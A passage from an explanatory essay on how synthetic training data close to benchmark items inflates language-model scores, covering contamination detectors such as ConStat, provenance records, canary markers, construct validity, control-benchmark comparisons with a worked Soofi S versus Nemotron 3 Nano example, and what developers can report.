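A detector could match the expert labels perfectly and still delete data that does no harm. For the topic-guided test, a generator wrote items on similar kinds of mathematics problem or related programming tasks, and three machine-learning researchers decided which were contaminated. Mehta describes these items as conceptually close to the benchmark but not paraphrases of it. Some may share a solution with a test item, but others may only be similar in topic, and training on the closest non-duplicates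 did not raise scores in the Olmo 3 experiments.

Speed also limits Mehta's method, which processes 1,000 items in about 15 minutes on one V100 GPU. That is fast enough for a small fine-tuning set, but at that rate, the 1.35 billion texts in Niklaus and colleagues' dataset would take about 340,000 GPU-hours. Generating those texts took about 14,700 GPU-hours, though on newer GPUs.

### Tests that need no training data

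Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can examine only the model. They can give it the beginning of a test question and see whether it completes the rest, or measure the probability it assigns to the question's wording. Both methods test for memorised text, and a model trained on a reworded question would not necessarily have memorised the original wording.

ConStat, the method that Dekoninck and colleagues built on their definition of contamination by effect, compares scores instead. It works as follows:

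1. Choose an existing reference benchmark, or have GPT-4 Turbo reword the original items or write about 1,000 new ones from a few examples.
2. Test about 20 reference models on both benchmarks, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
3. Fit a smooth curve Ĥ that predicts a model's original score from its reference score.
4. Calculate the excess for the model M under suspicion: δ̂ = S_D(M) − Ĥ(S_R(M)).
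5. Redraw the reference models and the test items at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate δ̂ each time. The spread shows whether luck could explain the excess.

Mistral 7B scored 39.0% on GSM8K, 8.3 points above the score predicted from newly written problems, with a lower 95% confidence bound of 4.5 points. An excess this large would be very unlikely if the model's score were not inflated (p = 0.15%).

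Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat by fine-tuning two small models in 70 different ways, each time on half of a benchmark, and kept the 61 runs that finished properly. Some runs used the original items and others used rewordings. With newly written reference items, ConStat detected 60 of the 61. The best rival method detected 43, even with its threshold tuned on clean benchmark items, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The only rival method that needed no such tuning detected 10.

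ConStat's estimates of the effect's size were also accurate (r² = 0.94). But Dekoninck and colleagues defined the true effect as the difference between a model's scores on the half it had trained on and on the other half. If training raises both scores equally, the true effect by this measure is zero.

Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves of MuSR by about 20 points. If ConStat used new MuSR mysteries as its reference, it would predict the raised score correctly and report no contamination.

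The problem is worse for synthetic data because ConStat obtains new items by few-shot generation, prompting a strong model with a few benchmark examples, and developers make training data the same way. Training on such data exposes a model to items very similar to ConStat's reference items, so its reference score rises along with its original score and the excess shrinks.

Only a comparison with a different benchmark could reveal a gain across all items of the original one, but that comparison also reflects other differences between the two tests. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its MathQA result. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this is because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA is multiple choice and requires an immediate answer. Practice on generated word problems could produce the same gap, and the statistic can't be used to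 distinguish between the two explanations.

Later training can also weaken the signs of contamination that detectors look for in a model, according to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025).

### Records of origin

Generated text is much easier to trace if its developers record what it was generated from. A word search of the finished dataset will miss a German paraphrase of a GPQA question. But if developers store each seed text with the text generated from it, an ordinary search for exact copies will find the original question among the seeds. They can run that search before they generate anything.

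A useful record would include the seeds, the topic list, the prompts, the generator's name and version, and the dataset before and after filtering. Some developers publish much of this. Niklaus and colleagues released their prompts, code and generated text. Ettinger and colleagues list every source in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture with its document and token counts, and mark each source as a new synthetic dataset, a recreation of an existing dataset, a reused dataset or a filtered version of outside data. The developers of phi-1.5 kept their topic list private.

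Outsiders used Soofi S's published training data to find the GPQA paraphrases, which Droste and colleagues had not noticed during training. Godey and colleagues searched the data of two other open models and estimated that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in OLMo 2's training set, compared with 1% for its predecessor.

Finding test questions in a model's training data is not enough to determine how much they raised its score. OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the rest. But Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also did better on those questions, by 10.9 points in science and mathematics and 14.2 in the humanities. Either the questions had leaked into Llama's training data too, or they are easier than the others.

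Records of origin also fail to reveal some duplicates. If a generator duplicates a test item by coincidence or from its memory of the benchmark, the record contains only a harmless topic such as "sums of sequences". Finding that duplicate still requires searching the generated text.

Some benchmarks include a marker string, typically a long random code, in their files so that developers can find and drop any file that contains it. Rewriting the questions with a generator would very probably remove the marker, because it belongs to the file rather than to each question and is irrelevant to writing a new version of a question.

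Published experiments have tested how different kinds of marker withstand rewriting, with similar results. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) planted several kinds in training text and then paraphrased all of it. Only 31% of the markers survived, but the test for whether a model had trained on the marked text remained almost as accurate. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a marked case above an unmarked one, fell from 0.90 to 0.86. The researchers credit markers that consist of an unusual association between topics, which, unlike a random code, is part of the meaning that a paraphrase preserves.

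*The Canary's Echo* (2025) describes a related experiment. Researchers put marked sentences into a generator's training data, 16 times each, and looked for traces in the text it produced. Their best test relied on pairs of neighbouring words from those sentences. A developer who searches for a benchmark's complete marker string would miss traces that small.

Developers who publish records also face criticism that more secretive competitors avoid. Spiesberger and colleagues could document the duplicates in Olmo 3 only because its data is open, and they warn readers not to conclude that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than other models. If readers drew that conclusion, developers would have a reason to keep their data private.

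## What a reported score still shows

Developers' filters miss most generated near-copies of test items, and outsiders can seldom search the training data themselves. Anyone who reads a benchmark score therefore has to interpret it without knowing how close the training data came to the test. The argument that such a score shows little has three premises:

1. People use a benchmark score as evidence about a target domain.
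2. The score is good evidence only if the test items are no easier for the model than other items in that domain.
3. Synthetic data close to the benchmark makes the test items easier for the model than the rest of the domain.

If all three are true, the score overstates the model's ability. Nobody can say by how much, because the error depends on data and training choices that readers can't see.

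The argument applies only to benchmark scores. A model that solves a problem nobody had solved before shows ability independently of any benchmark.

### The domain behind the score

Construct validity is a term from psychological testing for whether a test measures the ability people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to language model benchmarks, which have construct validity to the degree that their scores support claims about the ability in question.

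In one review, 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Of these papers, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for a similar ability, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed chose any items at random, so the sample can be unrepresentative. AIME, a mathematics competition taken without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, even if it had never trained on anything like AIME.

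Whether a score supports a claim also depends on how broad the claim is. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised its scores over time. People who cite those scores as evidence of general logical reasoning need a further argument.

Developers who aim to include every common task in the training data could object that a benchmark score raised by practice on similar tasks is not misleading.

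A developer may use a benchmark score as evidence of how well a model will handle the tasks that users bring. The score predicts a customer's success rate only if training covered the benchmark and the customer's tasks to about the same degree. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks that its training covered and 50% of the others. If training covered the whole benchmark, the model will score 90%. But a customer will see a success rate of 82% if training covered 80% of their tasks, and 66% if it covered 40%.

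Few benchmarks could support that assumption. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. The objection defends the training method well, but it increases the need for a representative benchmark.

### Rankings when every model has had some exposure

Most readers use scores to compare models, and an error that affects every model equally can leave their ranking unchanged. If every model has memorised the same share c of the answers, a model with accuracy p on the remaining questions scores c + (1 − c)p. Each lead shrinks by the factor 1 − c, but the order stays the same. With c = 20%, a lead of 5 points becomes 4.

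Unequal exposure to test material can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A would solve 60% of the items without memorisation and model B 65%, and B has memorised nothing. A overtakes B once it has memorised more than 12.5% of the answers.

Models can gain different amounts from the same exposure to test questions. Godey and colleagues mixed the same test sets into the training of two Gaperon models that had scored equally on MMLU, and the larger model ended up 15 points ahead.

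*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* describes an attempt to measure how much models differ in this respect. It defines the error in model θ's score as

Δ(θ) = s_B(θ) − s_0(θ)

where s_B is the expected score on the benchmark's distribution and s_0 the expected score on an ideal distribution free of contamination. Two models with the same score can have very different values of Δ.

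Since nobody can observe s_0, the researchers looked for indirect evidence. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passes a multiple-choice question on to a second copy as fully as it can, and the second copy answers. In the noisy condition, several copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the last copy answers from the combined result. Noise should not raise scores, so the researchers interpret a higher score in the noisy condition as a sign that the fragments led the model to recall the question. They found that scores rose in several models, by differing amounts.

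This is weak evidence of contamination. Rewriting a question involves working on it, so several rewrites may contain useful hints even if the model has never seen the test. The audit also used only 100 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. With that much error and several numbers of copies tested, some score increases are likely to occur by chance.

Comparisons with newer tests give mixed results. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), which introduced LBPP, reports that models ranked differently on LBPP than on either HumanEval or MBPP. LBPP is harder, so some of the changes may reflect skill with hard problems. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, reports that model rankings mostly matched the trends on HumanEval.

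Rankings are therefore somewhat more reliable than scores, mainly where models are far apart. Even a large lead can come from unequal exposure or, as with the Gaperon models, from equal exposure that helped one model more, so it does not prove greater ability. Fine-tuning the models equally before the test can remove differences in how much they have practiced the format, but a lead of two or three points is still open to doubt.

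### Gains that carry over, and private tests that saturate

The evidence leaves the third premise the most open to challenge. In the Olmo 3 experiments, training on texts that were only similar to test items did not raise scores. Some gains also carry over to other benchmarks. For example, training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* also reports that gains on the benchmarks used in development largely carried over to a suite the developers had set aside.

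These results limit the premise but don't refute it. Although most topic-guided data may be harmless, topic guidance makes real duplicates more likely. A partly real gain can still mislead if it is larger on the test than in the rest of the domain.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, found no meaningful difference in how saturated public and private benchmarks were. This also challenges the idea that leaked or imitated test items inflate scores, because if they did, one might expect benchmarks with secret items to stay difficult for longer.

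A benchmark is saturated, in their sense, when its scores no longer separate the leading models. They measured this for 60 benchmarks with an index that compares the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with its standard error:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. On MATH500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

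That standard error is larger than the usual one because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. MATH500's 500 problems therefore count as about 22. Using all 500 lowers the standard error to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which counts as low. The same change leaves the order of the benchmarks fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stay in the same one of the five bands.

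The comparison of public and private benchmarks has a more serious weakness, because it includes 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If half of all private benchmarks were saturated, the share in a random sample of four would have a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed a very large difference between the two groups.

Saturation also differs from inflation. Scores can bunch together because the leading models have all mastered the task, and contamination can spread scores apart if only one developer's training data is close to the test.

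Even if private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones, the third premise could still be true. Secrecy protects only the test items, so a model trained on generated data of the same kind could still improve on them, much as models did on unseen MuSR mysteries. Akhtar and colleagues also argue that secrecy cannot prevent scores from converging once the general character of a test is widely known. Their result is a better argument against relying on privacy than against the premise.

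### Splitting a gain with a control benchmark

How much of a gain carries over is something developers can measure. Suppose one model scores higher than another, or than its own earlier version. With a control benchmark from the same domain, the gain splits into two parts:

gain on the test = gain on the control + (gain on the test − gain on the control)

The first term is the gain shared by both benchmarks, and the bracketed term is the gain specific to the test. If a model gains 12 points on the test and 9 on the control, 9 points are shared and 3 are specific to the test.

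Separating shared gains from benchmark-specific ones requires a suitable control benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend one on which the model scores well above chance, since a control score near chance would make every gain look specific. The control must also be uncontaminated, because if the training data is close to both benchmarks, the shared gain will include the inflation.

The two tests should also be similarly difficult, because the same improvement in skill can raise the score more on one test than on the other. ConStat corrects for this by converting scores from one scale to the other, but it needs about 20 reference models.

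Two benchmarks with the same label may not be comparable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings agreed. Rankings from two benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, were often no more alike than rankings from benchmarks of different capabilities. For example, the ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

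In some cases, scores on benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than scores on benchmarks that test the same concept. If the control has the same format as the test, practice in that format raises both scores and counts as shared gain, whereas with a control in a different format it counts as gain specific to the test. If a developer reports one control of each kind, readers can estimate how much of the gain comes from format.

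The agreement across capabilities may be weaker among similar models. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones on almost any test of ability. The choice of control probably matters more when comparing two models of the same size.

### Soofi S against Nemotron 3 Nano

Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano are convenient to compare with this method because they share an architecture and Droste and colleagues evaluated both with the same prompts and settings. Soofi S scored slightly higher than Nemotron 3 Nano on the two older coding tests but much lower on LBPP, which uses new problems written to avoid contamination.

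The number of problems in each test determines the sampling error. HumanEval has 164 problems and the MBPP test split has 500, according to *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024), and LBPP has 161. For two models with scores p₁ and p₂ on n problems, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]

if their errors are independent.

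| Test | Problems | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 73.8 | 72.2 | +1.6 | 4.9 |
| MBPP | 500 | 70.2 | 67.5 | +2.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP | 161 | 31.0 | 38.1 | −7.1 | 5.3 |

With LBPP as the control, the shared part is −7.1 points, so the specific part is 1.6 + 7.1 = 8.7 points on HumanEval and 2.7 + 7.1 = 9.8 points on MBPP. Taken at face value, these results mean that Soofi S is the weaker programmer and that its lead on the older tests comes entirely from something specific to those tests.

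The sampling error is too large to support that conclusion. None of the three differences is 1.5 times its standard error. Each specific part combines the errors of two tests, so its standard error is 7.2 points for HumanEval and 6.0 for MBPP. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −5 to 23 points for HumanEval and from about −2 to 22 for MBPP. The specific part averages 9.3 points across the two older tests, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

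The control, LBPP, would need about 290 problems for the MBPP result to reach twice its standard error. No number of LBPP problems would be enough for the HumanEval result, because HumanEval's own standard error of 4.9 points is more than half of the 8.7-point result.

These standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because both models attempted the same problems and probably failed on many of the same ones. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the standard errors would shrink by about 30%, and the MBPP result would pass the usual threshold for significance. Nemotron 3 Nano's HumanEval score corresponds to 118.4 problems, which suggests that the evaluation averaged several attempts at each problem, and averaging also removes some noise. Results for each problem would allow an exact calculation.

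Comparing Soofi S with other models in the same report gives a similar picture. The table shows its lead over each model, in points, and the parts specific to the older tests:

| Compared with | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP | Specific to HumanEval | Specific to MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | +1.6 | +2.7 | −7.1 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B | +10.8 | +7.4 | −1.1 | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | +6.7 | +4.4 | −1.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
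| Ministral 3 14B | +12.9 | +11.4 | +4.0 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +13.6 | +3.5 | +8.6 | 5.0 | −5.1 |

Nine of the ten specific parts are positive, but this is much weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because every row uses the same LBPP score for Soofi S. If Soofi S scored low on those 161 problems by chance, that inflates all ten figures.

Even if the specific part is real, it could have several causes, and the scores are not enough to tell them apart. LBPP is harder than the older benchmarks, and Soofi S might be worse at hard problems. Its developers also gave code instruction data a smaller share of the training mixture than NVIDIA did, to make room for German. That smaller share could hurt performance more on difficult tasks than on simple ones. Another possibility is that the training data is close to the older benchmarks.

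The German versions don't help either. Soofi S was 3.3 points behind Nemotron 3 Nano on German HumanEval and 4.3 points ahead on German MBPP. Both models scored at least 12 points higher on German MBPP than on the English original, so the German and English versions of MBPP cannot be equally difficult.

Still, the control changes how one reads the report's summary. Droste and colleagues report that their data raised English coding scores by 2.2 points, the average gain on HumanEval and MBPP. Including LBPP turns that average into a loss of 0.9 points. This calculation is possible because they reported LBPP separately, and they named it as the one coding test on which Soofi S trailed.

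### What developers can report

A control benchmark is the easiest addition, since it takes only one more evaluation. It is more convincing if the developers chose it in advance and didn't use it to select data. Otherwise they can pick whichever control makes the gain look general.

Some open developers now reserve whole suites for this purpose. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, from January 2025, separates development benchmarks from held-out ones and urges other developers to say which are which. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues reserved MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Math, LBPP and BBH, each matched to a broad ability they wanted to develop in pretraining. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small model with a fully auditable training run, uses the same division as OLMo 2.

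The label "held-out" needs a definition. OLMo 2's results list GSM8K as a held-out test, yet the developers trained on its training split and used its test set to judge a mathematics dataset. A reader would want to know separately whether the developers looked at a test's scores during development, whether they trained on its training split, and whether they generated data from it.

A reserved suite also loses value over time. MMLU-Pro was held out for both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, but the team already knew the OLMo 2 results when it began work on Olmo 3. Small models can also score so low that their results give almost no evidence of whether gains carry over. After pretraining, OLMo 2 1B scored 11.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%, and 3.3% on GSM8K.

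Testing a model on problems written after its training data was finalized rules out copies of the test items in that data, including paraphrased ones. LiveCodeBench records when each contest problem appeared, so evaluators can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. *TRACER* (2026) describes the benchmark's sixth version, which still selects problems by date.

A recently published problem may not require a new method, because contest authors reuse algorithms. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of about three quarters of CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's data, so a problem published tomorrow may well have a semantic duplicate in data collected years ago. Training on thousands of older contest problems also helps a model solve new ones.

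Restricting the dates also leaves fewer problems, which makes the score less precise. LiveCodeBench estimates that the choice of problems changes scores by 1 to 1.5 points, based on sets of 349 drawn from its 511. That is about the variation expected from overlapping subsets of a fixed pool. For a score of 50% on 349 entirely new problems, the standard error is 2.7 points.

Bean et al. and Akhtar et al. both recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, but scores from different versions are then no longer directly comparable. If the new problems are 5 points harder, an unchanged model will appear to get worse, so evaluators need to rerun older models on each new version.

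Developers can also stop reporting scores on a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company did this in February 2026 with a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks that it had helped create. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark. These were usually tests that rejected correct solutions. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

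The flaws lower scores and the leaks raise them, so nobody knows whether the total is too high or too low. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible without inside knowledge, such as a parameter name missing from the task description. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about the same as the rise in the benchmark's best score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

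OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where it found fewer and milder leaks, and says it will invest in privately written tests. In its benchmark GDPval, experts write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the answers. This approach is expensive, and developers can still generate similar tasks, but keeping the tests secret at least prevents direct leaks.

Uncertainty is easier to report than any of this. A standard error can be calculated from just the score and the number of items. Results for each item would be better, because they allow paired comparisons like the one Soofi S lacks. Desai and colleagues released such results for all 56 of their benchmarks.

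Finally, developers can publish the seeds and prompts behind their synthetic data, or at least the data itself. NVIDIA released large parts of its model's training data with *Nemotron 3 Nano*, including synthetic pretraining sets and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sets. Droste and colleagues list every source in Soofi S's mixture and how often they repeated it. They estimate that outsiders can rebuild about 99% of the mixture, everything except a licensed newspaper archive.

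A list of seeds is useful even to readers who never search the data. If the list shows that developers generated training questions from 24 benchmarks, readers know to discount gains on those 24 and look for a control among other benchmarks.
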